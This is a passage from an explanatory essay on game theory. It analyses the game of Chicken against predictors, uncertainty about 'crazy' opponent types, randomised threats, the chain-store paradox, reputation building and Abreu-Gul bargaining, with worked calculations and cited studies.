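Real opponents sometimes predict wrongly, and then Alice may have to carry out her threat. Suppose that, with probability r, the predictor is right about how she would respond to a dare, whatever her policy. The threshold that follows is calculated from the payoffs used here and is not a published result.

If Alice's policy is dd, a correct prediction makes him swerve and she gets 0. A wrong one makes him dare, and they crash. If her policy is ds, a correct prediction makes him dare and she gets −1. A wrong one makes him swerve out of needless caution, and she dares and gets 0. So:

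- expected utility of dd = −10(1 − r)
- expected utility of ds = −r

The policy dd is better than ds if 10(1 − r) is less than r, that is, if r exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. The other two policies never help, since they differ from dd and ds only in making her swerve when he has already swerved. At 95 percent accuracy she expects −0.5 from dd and −0.95 from ds. At 85 percent she expects −1.5 from dd and −0.85 from ds, so she should give way. If the payoff from a crash were −100, dd would be better only if the predictor were right more than 100 times in 101.

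*Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) derives a general formula for cases where the predictor and the other player act without seeing each other's move. With the payoffs used here, it gives 19/21 (about 90.5 percent). This is slightly below 10/11 because, if Alice plans to swerve, she can no longer take advantage of a predictor who has swerved by mistake. She gets −1/2 in that case instead of 0, which makes swerving a little less attractive.

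The threshold depends heavily on what a collision costs. In a smaller version of the number game, the players share 3 dollars and each asks for 1 or 2. Asking for 1 guarantees a dollar, while asking for 2 brings 2 dollars if the predictor is right and nothing otherwise, so asking for 2 is better if he is right more than half the time.

All these calculations assume, as Brams and Kilgour do explicitly, that the predictor acts mechanically on his prediction, but a more reflective predictor might not. If he is right 95 percent of the time and knows that Alice has worked out that daring pays, he should swerve even when he predicts that she will swerve, because her reasoning is better evidence than his prediction. If he is right only 85 percent of the time and knows she has worked out that swerving pays, he should always dare. In both cases his prediction no longer affects what he does, and the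 players end up in one of the two pure equilibria of the ordinary game.

Brams and Kilgour were mainly interested in games where accurate prediction helps both sides. They found eight such games among the 57 in which no outcome is best for both players. One is their model of the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, with Israel as the predictor. Whatever Israel does, Iran prefers to develop weapons, and the only equilibrium is that Iran develops them and Israel attacks, though both would prefer that Iran refrain and Israel hold off. If we treat Iran's ranking of the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, as utilities, and r is the probability that Israel predicts Iran's choice correctly, Iran expects 3r + (1 − r) from refraining and 2r + 4(1 − r) from developing. Refraining is better if r is above 3/4, so in this model accurate Israeli intelligence about Iran can benefit Iran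 too.

Chicken is not one of the eight. Brams and Kilgour, who cast the United States as the predictor in the Cuban missile crisis, also deny that Chicken is the right model of the crisis. In Chicken, the United States would have preferred an air strike to a blockade if it knew that the Soviet Union was withdrawing its missiles. They argue that attacking departing missiles would have seemed dishonourable, and they quote Robert Kennedy's fear of "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". They also cite his warning that the Americans would remove the bases if the Soviets did not. Kennedy's fear is good evidence about American preferences, but his warning is weaker evidence, because a government playing Chicken would have given the same warning whether or not it meant it.

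### Does the foreseen player choose first?

In the argument for dd, Alice's policy counts as settled before the predictor acts, although she acts after him. Macé and colleagues justify this by distinguishing clock time from the order of prediction. The predictor moves first, but he has already worked out what Alice would do and is responding to it.

In the online discussion of the number game, one participant objects that the human who writes down 9 has simply made a move, not a binding commitment. Schelling's buyer, by contrast, had a bet that would cost him $5,000 to break. Another participant replies that the effect on the game is identical. A commitment works by removing options the other side thinks you might take, and a perfect prediction removes them just as thoroughly. The effect would be the same if the human wrote down 9 in full view and left the room.

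The reply is convincing if the prediction depends on what Alice will do. Craig defends this kind of dependence for divine foreknowledge, arguing that if a person were going to choose differently, God would have known something different. The same can be true of the predictor without anything travelling backwards in time, because he may have examined Alice's character the night before, and her character also produces her choice at the wheel. But this limits the dependence. If he judged her by her driving record alone, a sudden resolution to dare would change her action without changing his prediction, and she would crash. She needs a disposition to dare that he could already detect when he made his prediction.

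A further objection is that the human in the number game is also predicting, since she has to foresee that the agent will write 1. On this view, the agent loses because it only reacts. Defenders of the example answer that the human cannot simulate the agent and only infers what it will do from its reputation. They are right, but the agent still loses because it only reacts. Alice likewise wins because the predictor takes her policy as given and plays his best response to it. If he instead dared against anyone planning to exploit him, and she knew it, she would have to swerve.

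### When both players predict

If each player can predict the other, neither player's policy obviously comes first. The best response in Chicken is to do the opposite of what the other player does. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* considers two players who both follow this rule and concludes that it leads to an infinite regress with no answer. Alice must work out what her opponent will do, which requires working out what he thinks she will do, and so on. If the players are bound to choose alike, neither can follow the rule. Otherwise, the rule is consistent with both outcomes in which exactly one player dares, but it doesn't select between them.

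Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, stopped the regress by requiring each player to ignore its prediction at least one time in a thousand. The players were simple learning programs that played Chicken repeatedly and adjusted their behaviour after each round. Each received 30 if both swerved and −30 if both dared. If only one dared, it received 40 and the other received 0. When the programs learned only from their own payoffs, one ended up always daring and the other always swerving, and small differences in their starting points determined which one dared.

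Hutter then had the programs account for how their opponents would learn. In one pairing, the program that assumed a faster-learning opponent gradually stopped using its predictions and moved towards always daring. Its opponent learned to swerve, and the daring program received close to 40 per game. A moderate degree of anticipation beat both lower and higher ones. When both programs used a simplified form of the calculation and assumed very fast learning, each calculated that daring would make the other swerve, and they could end up crashing. These programs followed gradients and did not reason about policies as Alice does, so they are weak evidence about what reasoners would do. They do show that the player who stops responding first gains the advantage, and that both players can try to do this.

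### The case for updating

An updateful reasoner can accept everything in the table of policies and still refuse to dare after seeing the predictor dare. Alice can no longer change his move, so daring would lose her 9 units and gain her nothing. She might want to have been ready to crash, because that would have been useful earlier, just as a buyer might want to have made Schelling's bet, but this is not a reason to crash now. If an updateful Alice knew she was about to meet a predictor, it would be worth paying a mechanic up to 1 unit to lock her steering. But she denies that it can be rational to behave as if her steering were locked when it is not.

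She can also explain away the greater success of drivers who follow dd. A predictor could just as well give prizes to people who would burn their savings, and those prizes would not make burning savings sensible.

The updateless reasoner answers that the predictor in Chicken is avoiding a crash, as any normal opponent would, and not rewarding foolishness for its own sake. The predictor responds only to what Alice would do, so if she can be relied on to dare, she doesn't need a mechanic to take away her choice. The updateful Alice would pay to lose that choice, which is awkward for her because it admits that she expects to use it in a way she now regrets.

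Much of the disagreement concerns a situation that neither side should expect to see. If the predictor is perfect and minds crashing, no one who follows dd will ever see him dare. If Alice follows dd and does see him dare, she learns that one of these assumptions was false, because he either mispredicted her or does not mind crashing. The updateful reasoner takes this as the strongest reason to reconsider. The updateless reasoner holds that these possibilities belonged in the prior from the start, and that if they were likely enough, dd was never the best policy.

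## When the predictor may be crazy

The policy dd gave Alice the best payoff in the game because the predictor was sure to avoid a crash, so she never had to carry out her threat. If some opponents dare no matter what she plans, dd will sometimes end in a crash, and she has to weigh those crashes against the races she wins with it. To do so, she needs a way to describe her uncertainty about the opponent's type.

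### Drawing the opponent's type

Game theory long had trouble with this kind of doubt. If two players do not know each other's payoffs, Alice's best action depends on what she believes about her opponent's payoffs, what she believes he believes about hers, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this regress with a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each player. The type includes everything private about the player that matters to the game, such as their payoffs and what they know. Each player learns only their own type, but both know the probabilities in the lottery.

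The players now know the full rules of the game, including the lottery, and lack only the result of one draw. Card players are in the same position after the deal, and game theory already had methods for analyzing card games. Harsanyi offered a second interpretation, in which chance picks the players from populations of mixed types. If Alice thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her opponent is crazy, she can imagine that he was drawn at random from 1,000 drivers, 50 of whom are crazy.

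The method can fail when both players are unsure about each other. A single lottery then has to match both players' beliefs, and sometimes none does, as Bonanno (2015) explains in a game theory textbook. Here only Alice is uncertain, so her own beliefs can supply the probabilities. The predictor knows his type and foresees her policy. Her estimate of the chance that he is crazy matters to him only through its effect on her policy.

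### Normal and crazy predictors

Macé and colleagues apply this method to Chicken with two types of predictor. A normal predictor plays the best response to Alice's policy, as before, while a crazy predictor dares regardless of her policy. The predictor is crazy with probability p. Alice sees him swerve or dare, but not his type, and then makes her move. She knows he is normal if he swerves, but he could be either type if he dares.

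The word "crazy" describes only what the predictor does, and he may have good reasons for it. In one of Bonanno's exercises, a "reckless" driver values winning at 100, a crash at 50 and being the one who swerves at 0. Daring is better for him whatever the other driver does, so swerving would be irrational. Macé and colleagues also call a predictor crazy if he dares by mistake or because he wrongly expects Alice to swerve. They mention that evolution might have given some opponents a preference for crashing.

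A commitment can have the same effect as an unusual preference. Harsanyi pointed out that an action a player cannot take can be analyzed as one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. A driver who has thrown away his steering wheel can therefore count as the same type as a driver who could not bear to swerve, so p has to include the chance that an otherwise ordinary opponent bound himself before he examined Alice's policy.

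Macé and colleagues concede that a crazy predictor may be quite unlikely in the driving game, but they think bargaining offers more plausible cases. An opponent may have committed to a demand on grounds of fairness, like the bargainers who would rather have no deal than an unfair one. He counts as crazy in this sense if he insists on 6 of the 10 units whatever Alice's policy is.

### The threshold for daring

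Against a crazy predictor, only the second letter of Alice's policy matters, because he always dares. Against a normal one, her payoffs are the same as before:

| Alice's policy | Payoff against a normal predictor | Payoff against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ss | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ds | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| sd | −1/2 | −10 | −1/2 − 9.5p |
| dd | 0 | −10 | −10p |

The policy sd is worse than dd unless the predictor is certain to be crazy, and ss does no better than ds. That leaves dd, with U(dd) = −10p, and ds, with U(ds) = −1. Alice should follow dd if p is below 1/10 and ds if it is above.

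Suppose p is 5 percent and Alice raced all 1,000 drivers in the crowd. With dd she would win 950 races and crash in 50, losing 500 units. With ds she would give way every time and lose 1,000 units. If 150 of the drivers were crazy, she would lose 1,500 units with dd, so ds would be better.

The threshold of 1/10 comes from Macé and colleagues. The general formula and the further thresholds below are calculations from the stated payoffs, not published results. Write win, yield and crash for Alice's payoffs from daring alone, swerving alone and colliding. Then dd brings win with probability 1 − p and crash with probability p, while ds always brings yield. She should follow dd if

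p < (win − yield) / (win − crash)

The numerator is what she gains when the threat works, and the denominator is the difference between her best and worst payoffs. If she lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 1/100. In the division game, where she gets 6 if she wins, 4 if she yields and nothing if the talks fail, the threshold is 2/6, or 1/3. Insisting on 6 can therefore be the best policy even when a quarter of opponents would never accept 4.

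The threshold also depends on what the stubborn type insists on. Suppose he insists on an even split, and Alice can demand 5 as well as 4 or 6. If she demands 5, she gets it from both types. Demanding 6 gains her only 1 more if it works and still leaves her with nothing if it fails, so the threshold falls to 1/6. Alice therefore has less reason to gamble that her opponent isn't stubborn when the stubborn type wants an even split than when he wants 6.

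Either of two changes to the normal opponents would also lower the threshold in the driving game. First, suppose normal predictors predict Alice's response correctly only 95 percent of the time. Her average loss is then 0.5 + 9.5p with dd and 0.95 + 0.05p with ds, so she should choose dd only if p is below 1/21. Even rare mistakes lower the threshold a lot, because they add crashes with normal opponents. Second, suppose 30 percent of opponents are timid drivers who always swerve. Alice beats them with either policy, so the threat gains her nothing against them. Her average loss from giving way after a dare falls from 1 to 0.7, and the threshold is 7 percent.

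### The same types without prediction

If the two drivers choose at the same moment and neither can predict the other, Alice should dare only if the total probability that her opponent dares is below 1/19. In the mixed equilibrium, that total must be exactly 1/19, or Alice would not be willing to randomise. Crazy drivers account for part of it, so normal drivers dare less often. If 3 percent of drivers are crazy, a normal driver dares only about 2.3 percent of the time. Alice still expects −10/19, as she did when every driver was normal.

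When p reaches 1/19, the normal type's probability of daring in the mixed equilibrium falls to zero. Above 1/19, Alice does better to swerve even if every normal driver swerves. A normal driver can work this out, so he dares and wins. Neither the mixed equilibrium nor the one in which Alice wins exists any longer.

Bonanno's exercise about the reckless driver is a game of this kind. Albert and Bill are both normal, and each values winning at 100, swerving at 85 and a crash at 0. Bill's type is common knowledge, but Bill thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Albert is reckless. Swerving guarantees Bill 85, while daring would bring him at most 80 because a reckless Albert would certainly dare. Bill therefore swerves, and Albert, who knows about Bill's doubt, does not. This is the only equilibrium without randomising, and Albert wins without doing anything reckless. If the drivers met repeatedly,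 he would have a motive to keep Bill in doubt.

Alice can tolerate a larger share of crazy opponents when the normal ones can predict her. With or without prediction, daring against a crazy opponent instead of swerving lowers her payoff by 9, so the difference must come from the normal type. Without prediction, daring helps her most if the normal opponent was going to swerve anyway, in which case it raises her payoff from −1/2 to 0. With prediction, he dares against ds but swerves against dd, so choosing dd raises her payoff from −1 to 0. This gain is twice as large, so normal opponents need to outnumber crazy ones by only nine to one instead of eighteen to one. In the division game, prediction raises the threshold from 1/5 to 1/3 for the same reason.

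The effect disappears if mutual swerving is no better for Alice than giving way alone. This is true of the drivers in the exercise, who each get 85 from swerving whatever the other does. Bill's threshold is 15 percent with or without prediction, and he would swerve against a predictor too.

In Alice's game, foresight hurts a normal opponent most when p is between 1/19 and 1/10. Suppose p is 8 percent. If he cannot predict her, Alice has to swerve because he might be crazy, and he wins. If he can predict her, she follows dd and he has to swerve, even though the crazy type is just as likely as before.

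### What a dare reveals

When Alice watched for drivers who accelerated at the start, the evidence had the same meaning whatever she planned to do about it. A predictor's dare is different, because how often normal predictors dare depends on her policy. Let n be the probability that a normal predictor dares, given her policy. By the usual rule for updating, the probability that a daring predictor is crazy is

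p / (p + (1 − p)n)

Under ds, every normal predictor dares, so n is 1, the formula gives p, and Alice learns nothing from a dare. Under dd, no normal predictor dares, so n is 0, the formula gives 1, and a dare tells her that he is crazy. In Bonanno's terms for equilibria, the two types pool (act alike) under ds and separate under dd. With 50 crazy drivers in the crowd of 1,000, Alice would see 1,000 dares under ds and 50 under dd.

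Alice cannot combine the two policies by threatening to dare, then swerving if the opponent dares because she concludes it must be crazy. A player who swerves whenever she sees a dare is following ds, whatever she tells herself beforehand. Normal predictors would foresee her reasoning and her swerve, so they would dare too. Her conclusion that only a crazy predictor dares is therefore true only if she does not swerve because of it.

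### Carrying out the threat

Suppose that p is 5 percent, Alice has adopted dd, and the predictor dares. When every predictor was normal, this could happen only if one of her assumptions was wrong. Now she expected it one time in twenty, so she can't justify abandoning the policy by saying this was unforeseen. She also knows that if she dares too, they will crash.

The updateful case for swerving is stronger here than before. A threat is useful because it deters somebody, but Alice's policy could never have deterred the predictor she faces, and the normal predictors it would have deterred are absent.

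The updateless reply is that normal predictors can foresee whether this argument would persuade her. The threat has value in the other 950 races only if she would carry it out in these 50. Similarly, an insurer would save money by refusing a claim after a fire, but if customers could have foreseen the refusal, they would never have paid any premiums.

The analogy is weaker for a single race, because an insurer has actually received premiums from its other customers, while Alice has received nothing. Her policy wins in races she might have had, and she has to decide whether those should count now that she knows she is not in one of them. The expected-utility calculation cannot settle this, because both sides accept it but disagree about whether to apply it before or after the dare.

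An updateful Alice always swerves after a dare, so she expects −1 whatever the probability p that her opponent is crazy. Adopting dd improves on this by 1 − 10p, which is at most 1 unit and falls as p rises. At 1 percent the advantage is 0.9. At 8 percent it is only 0.2, and to get it she must accept an 8 percent chance of a crash. If she has slightly underestimated p and it is actually 12 percent, dd is worse by 0.2. Above 10 percent, the updateless policy is also to swerve, so the two approaches agree.

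### Threats that leave something to chance

So far Alice has chosen between always daring after a dare and never doing so, but she could also randomise her response. In a game of pure conflict, a player randomises to keep the opponent guessing. *Randomization of threats and promises* (Schelling, 1959) argued that the purpose is usually different when the players also share interests. Such players are often "more concerned with making the other player anticipate one's mode of play". A random threat can be entirely open, provided the opponent knows the odds. A chapter title in Schelling (1980), "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", describes the policy that suits Alice.

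Suppose she dares if the predictor swerves, and dares with probability x if he dares. A normal predictor who foresees x, but not the device's outcome, gets −1 from swerving. Daring gives him −10 with probability x and 0 otherwise, or −10x on average. He therefore swerves if x is above 1/10, so a threat to crash slightly more than one time in ten deters him as completely as a threat to crash every time.

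Against normal predictors, Alice still gets 0. Against a crazy one, she crashes one time in ten and gives way the other nine, for an average of −1.9. Her expected utility is therefore about −1.9p, compared with −10p for dd and −1 for ds:

| Share of crazy predictors | dd | ds | Dare one time in ten after a dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −0.5 | −1 | about −0.1 |
| 30 percent | −3 | −1 | about −0.57 |
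| 60 percent | −6 | −1 | about −1.14 |

The random threat is better than dd if there is any chance that the predictor is crazy. Giving way for certain is better than the random threat only if p is above 10/19, or about 53 percent. These figures are again calculated from the payoffs, not taken from published results. Alice could also promise to swerve some of the time if he swerves, which would let her threaten an even lower chance of a crash. But the promise lowers her expected payoff overall when p is below 10/19, and above that figure she still does better by giving way for certain.

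She has to know how much the normal predictor minds a crash. If his payoff from one is −4 instead of −10, a threat to dare one time in ten gives him an expected loss from crashes of only 0.4, and he will dare. She then gets −1.9 against both types. To deter him, she must threaten to dare more than a quarter of the time. Her expected loss is then about 3.25p, so giving way is better once p exceeds 4/13, or about 31 percent. If she is unsure about his payoff, she may prefer a larger threat than the minimum.

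Randomising makes the crash much rarer, but Alice must still be willing to carry out the threat. Nine times in ten the device selects swerving, which she wants to do anyway. One time in ten it selects daring against an opponent she knows to be crazy, and if she obeys she loses the same 9 units as before. If a normal predictor foresees that she would disobey, or spin again until the device selected swerving, then the true value of x is zero and he will dare. Alice therefore needs either a mechanism she cannot override or the updateless disposition to obey.

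Whether any of this works depends on what the predictor can foresee. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which one player can pay to analyse a robot that will act for the other. The analysis may reveal the robot's action or only the probability of each action. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows the robot's next move can win every time, but knowing that it plays each move a third of the time is no help.

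Kovařík and colleagues also describe a trust game in which a player can exploit an opponent who sees the probabilities of the player's actions but not the outcome. An investor who trusts a robot gains 20 if it cooperates and loses 100 if it steals her money. If she can see only the probabilities, the robot's owner can have it steal almost one time in six, and trusting it will still be slightly better for her than walking away. Alice does something similar when she lowers her threat to just over one in ten. Both choose probabilities that are barely enough to keep the opponent doing what they want.

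Alice gains nothing by randomising if the predictor foresees the outcome of the device. A normal predictor will swerve when the device is going to tell her to dare, and dare otherwise. With x at 1/10, she wins one race in ten against him and gives way in the other nine. Her expected utility for any x is −1 + x(1 − 10p), which is highest at x = 1 if p is below 1/10 and at x = 0 if p is above 1/10. Her best policy is therefore once again dd when p is below 1/10 and ds when it is above.

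Kovařík and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume that an AI agent's action can be predicted perfectly, because the agent may have a source of randomness that no one else can predict. Similarly, a predictor who studied Alice's character the night before may know how she would use a coin flip but not how the coin will land.

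## When normal players imitate crazy ones

In a single race, a 1 percent chance of meeting a crazy opponent lowers Alice's expected payoff by only 0.1 units if she follows dd. But the same small chance can decide the outcome when players meet repeatedly or can hold out for a long time, because a normal player may then imitate a crazy one. Others who suspect that the player is crazy will give way later, which can make up for the losses from a few early clashes.

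### The chain-store paradox

Economists first analysed this kind of imitation in markets. In a game that Reinhard Selten devised, a chain store has branches in many towns and faces one potential rival in each. The rivals decide in turn, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. A rival can enter the market or stay out. If he enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a version with payoffs such as these:

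| | Rival's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, store shares | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rival enters, store fights | −1/2 | −1 |

Entering a town is like daring in Chicken, and the store must then either give way and share the market or cause a crash. In the last town, it has no later rivals to frighten, so it shares, and the rival enters. Nothing the store does in the second-to-last town can change this, so it shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters.

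Selten called this a paradox because a store with many towns to defend seems to have good reason to fight early. His argument implies that a rival who has seen the store fight a hundred times should still be certain it will share with him.

Kreps and Wilson removed the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure whether the store is normal. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 stores are crazy and always fight. The last rival enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is below 1/2. Normal stores share the market in the last town, so he enters unless at least half of the stores he could be facing are crazy.

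In the second-last town, a normal store may fight to make the last rival think it is crazy. If all normal stores fought, a fight would reveal nothing and the last rival would still enter. If none did, a fight would prove the store crazy, so every normal store would want to fight. In equilibrium, normal stores therefore fight just often enough that half of the stores that fight are crazy. If a proportion p of stores are crazy, a proportion 2p fight. The second-last rival enters only if 2p is below 1/2, so p must be below 1/4.

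The same reasoning gives a threshold of 1/8 with three towns left and 1/16 with four, so it halves with each additional town. With 100 crazy stores in 1,000, a rival stays out whenever at least four towns remain:

| Towns left | Normal stores that would fight, out of 900 | All stores that would fight, out of 1,000 | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 400 | enter |
| 4 | 700 | 800 | stay out |
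| 5 or more | 900 | 1,000 | stay out |

A normal store loses 1 by fighting instead of sharing. It recovers this on average because the next rival, now indifferent between entering and staying out, stays out half the time, and the store gains 2 when that happens. Even if only one store in 1,000 is crazy, rivals stay out when more than ten towns remain. In a chain of 1,000 towns, a normal store gets nearly 2 per town, but it would get nothing if rivals were sure it was normal.

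Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results without assuming that anyone might enjoy a price war. In their model, rivals suspect that the store may follow a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. A reputation for fighting is worth more if the store has more towns to defend or cares more about future profits. As the rivals' doubts shrink towards zero, so does the probability of a price war, but a price war would still deter later rivals. The theory is hard to test because a successful reputation leaves few fights to observe. Milgrom and Roberts cite shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but concede it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter anyone else.

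Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that a similar equilibrium exists even when every rival knows that the store is normal but is unsure whether the other rivals know it.

Imitation takes longer to become worthwhile with the driving payoffs. Suppose Alice meets a series of opponents who each move first and cannot predict her. Crashing leaves her 9 units worse off than giving way, and each later opponent who swerves gains her only 1, so a crash must make at least nine of them swerve to make up for the loss. Kreps and Wilson found that deterrence still works in such cases if the series is long enough, though play near the end becomes more complicated.

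### A guarantee for a patient player

These results depend on which crazy type the rivals think they might face. A small chance that the store always shares would not deter anyone. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by cleverly choosing which small doubt to assume. *Lecture 9* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT teaching slides, describes a later theorem that largely confirms this for games between long-lived players.

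Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and observes all earlier play. The Stackelberg strategy is the pure strategy to which the long-lived player would most like to be publicly committed. They showed that if the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always plays this strategy, then a sufficiently patient normal player gets almost as much in every Nash equilibrium as it would with that commitment, whatever other types are possible.

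In Chicken, the Stackelberg strategy is to dare, and a known commitment to it yields a payoff of 0. Suppose that Alice races a long series of opponents, that the two drivers in each race choose simultaneously, and that the opponents initially think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is crazy. An opponent dares only if he thinks the probability that she will dare is at most 1/19. Since a crazy driver always dares, if Alice then dares, the probability that she is crazy rises at least nineteenfold by Bayes' rule.

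The first crash raises opponents' estimate of the probability that Alice is crazy to at least 19 in 1,000, and the second raises it to at least 361 in 1,000. Multiplying it by 19 again would take it above 1, so if Alice dares every time, she crashes with at most two opponents in any equilibrium. If opponents initially put the probability at one in a million, the limit is four.

Alice loses 20 units in total from the two crashes. Over 1,000 races, her loss averages 0.02 per race, compared with about 0.53 in the mixed equilibrium. If she is impatient, the crashes may not be worth it. If each race counts for 10 percent less than the one before, she loses up to 19 units from the two crashes, but only 10 from giving way in every race forever.

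The theorem only gives a lower limit on Alice's payoff, so she may have a better strategy than always daring. Her opponents only need to expect her to dare. They don't have to be convinced that she is crazy, because they will also expect her to dare if they think that normal drivers imitate crazy ones.

Levine and Fudenberg's result needs modification when the players move in turn, because two different strategies may then look the same to an observer. For example, if customers never buy from a shop, nobody learns whether it would have treated them honestly, so even a patient and honest shop cannot earn a reputation. Alice does not have this problem in Chicken if the opponent moves first, because the only opponents who don't learn how she responds to a dare are those who swerve, which is what she wants.

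Reputations can also fade. Wolitzky describes how this happens in games where opponents receive only unreliable reports of what the long-lived player did. Once they strongly expect her to dare, a single report that she swerved hardly changes their minds, so she can occasionally swerve without much harm to her reputation. A normal player does this repeatedly, and her opponents eventually learn that she is not committed. The patient player's guarantee still holds because it concerns her average payoff from the start, and the distant future contributes little to that average. Reputations can last if there is always a small chance that the player's type has changed.

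The guarantee is much weaker if the opponent is long-lived too. In another of Wolitzky's examples, two equally patient players each get 1 if both choose a particular action and nothing otherwise. Each may be committed to that action, and both would benefit if these commitments were believed. But if the commitments are unlikely enough, there are equilibria in which both players get almost nothing. The more convincing a player has to be before the other responds, the longer it takes, and the eventual gain may not justify the delay.

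### When both sides imitate

Kreps and Wilson also considered a store that repeatedly faces the same rival, when either of them may be crazy, so each has a reputation to protect. A normal player keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, which Kreps and Wilson call a game of "chicken". Unless both are crazy, the game ends when one side backs down and reveals that it is normal.

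*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) applied this idea to the division of a good. Each bargainer may be a stubborn type who always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and refuses anything less. A normal bargainer may demand the same share as a stubborn type to look stubborn. Let the two demands be a₁ and a₂, as fractions of the whole, with a₁ + a₂ > 1. Both cannot be met, so one side has to concede.

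A normal bargainer could also suggest a compromise, but this would reveal that she is normal, because only a normal bargainer would do it. Suppose Alice has revealed herself and her opponent has not. By some date, she would be sure enough of his stubbornness to give in. A normal opponent would not reveal himself just before that date, because he would be about to win. Alice therefore gains nothing by waiting until then and gives in earlier, and the same argument applies to the earlier date. Abreu and Gul showed that when both sides can make offers frequently, she concedes almost at once unless he has also revealed himself. Suggesting a compromise therefore amounts to conceding, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede.

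Suppose Alice and her opponent both demand 6 of the 10 units, and delay reduces the value of any share to them by 10 percent a year. By conceding now, the opponent gets 4 units. Waiting costs him 10 percent of this, or 0.4 units a year. If Alice concedes, he gains 2 extra units, so waiting is worth exactly what it costs if she concedes at a rate of 0.2 a year. In general, player i must concede at the rate

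λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1)

where rⱼ is the other player's discount rate, the rate at which delay reduces the value of a share. The numerator is the other player's cost of waiting, and the denominator is what he stands to gain. As in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each side's behaviour keeps the other indifferent.

Only normal bargainers concede, so the longer someone holds out, the more likely they are to be stubborn. If the initial probability is zᵢ, it grows to zᵢ multiplied by e^(λᵢt) after t years, where λᵢ is the rate at which that bargainer concedes, and reaches 1 when t is −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ. Suppose Alice has a 10 percent chance of being stubborn and her opponent has a 1 percent chance. If each concedes at a rate of 0.2 per year, her probability would reach 1 after 11.5 years and his after 23 years.

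But the two dates have to coincide. If a normal opponent were certain after 11.5 years that Alice was stubborn, he would have no reason to wait longer and would concede then. A normal Alice would foresee this and refuse to concede shortly before, which contradicts the steady rate of conceding that keeps him indifferent.

The opponent's reputation takes longer to build, so the opponent must make up the difference at the start by conceding immediately with an overall probability of 0.9. Stubborn opponents never concede, so a normal one concedes at once with a probability of about 0.91. Out of 1,000 opponents of both types, 900 concede at once, leaving 90 normal and 10 stubborn ones. Those who remain are as likely to be stubborn as Alice is, and the two reputations grow together from there.

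A normal Alice gets 6 units if her opponent concedes immediately. Otherwise she can do no better than concede and get 4, so she averages 5.8, while a normal opponent gets only 4. Alice gets almost her entire demand because of a difference between two fairly small probabilities.

If each bargainer had a 10 percent chance of being stubborn, neither would concede immediately. They could wait for up to 11.5 years, and a normal bargainer on either side would expect just 4 units, no more than they would get by conceding at the start. On average, at least 2 of the 10 units would be lost, almost entirely because of delay. The bargainers would fail to reach any agreement only if both were stubborn, which would happen 1 percent of the time.

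### Why greed weakens a bluff

Abreu and Gul's formula shows that a larger demand can weaken a bargainer. Keep both probabilities of stubbornness at 10 percent, but suppose Alice demands 7 units while her opponent still demands 6. Her rate of concession falls to 0.1 and his to about 0.13. Her reputation now takes longer to build than his, so she has to concede at once with a probability of about 44 percent. Her larger demand leaves less for her opponent if he concedes, so he loses less by waiting, and it increases what he gains if she backs down.

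Patience strengthens a bargainer. If both demand 6 but Alice loses only 5 percent a year from delay, her opponent's concession rate halves, and he must concede immediately with a probability of about 68 percent.

These advantages become decisive when stubborn types are rare. With demands of 7 and 6 and a one-in-a-million chance that each side is stubborn, Alice concedes at once about 97 percent of the time instead of 44 percent. Bargainers therefore have good reason to imitate a moderate type. Abreu and Gul proved that if every demand has some stubborn type to imitate, and the chance of stubbornness shrinks to zero at the same pace on both sides, player i's share in the limit is at least rⱼ/(r₁ + r₂). Equally patient bargainers split the good evenly, almost without delay. If Alice loses 5 percent a year to delay and her opponent loses 10 percent, she gets two-thirds.

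Rubinstein's model of alternating offers gives the same division when the intervals between offers are short and equal, but a different one if one side has to wait longer to respond. In the teaching notes *Bargaining and Reputation*, Levin (2006) points out that the earlier models of bargaining under uncertainty were very sensitive to who makes offers and how quickly. In Abreu and Gul's model, these details stop mattering once offers are frequent. This result depends on the stubborn types being completely inflexible. If one of them demanded 6 but would secretly take 5, an opponent could offer 5 to find out, and these details might matter again.

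The other important assumption is that there are enough types to imitate. If the only stubborn types on either side demand 6, and the two bargainers are equally patient and equally likely to be stubborn, they have no moderate type to imitate. They then lose at least 2 units on average, however rare stubborn types become. This loss depends on the two sides being exactly matched, since almost any difference in their demands or patience would make one of them concede quickly.

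### Stubborn types in the laboratory

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) tested whether people bargain like this by implementing the Abreu-Gul model in laboratory experiments and deliberately introducing stubborn types. Subjects imitated these types, as the theory predicts. Some also opened with the complementary demand, which accepts what a stubborn bargainer asks for.

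The theory predicted quantities less accurately. Subjects made aggressive demands more often than it predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, by contrast, subjects could commit to demands and mostly settled near an even split. People evidently copy stubbornness when they know that some bargainers really are stubborn, so those even splits do not show that people are generally unwilling to bluff.

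### Where crazy types come from

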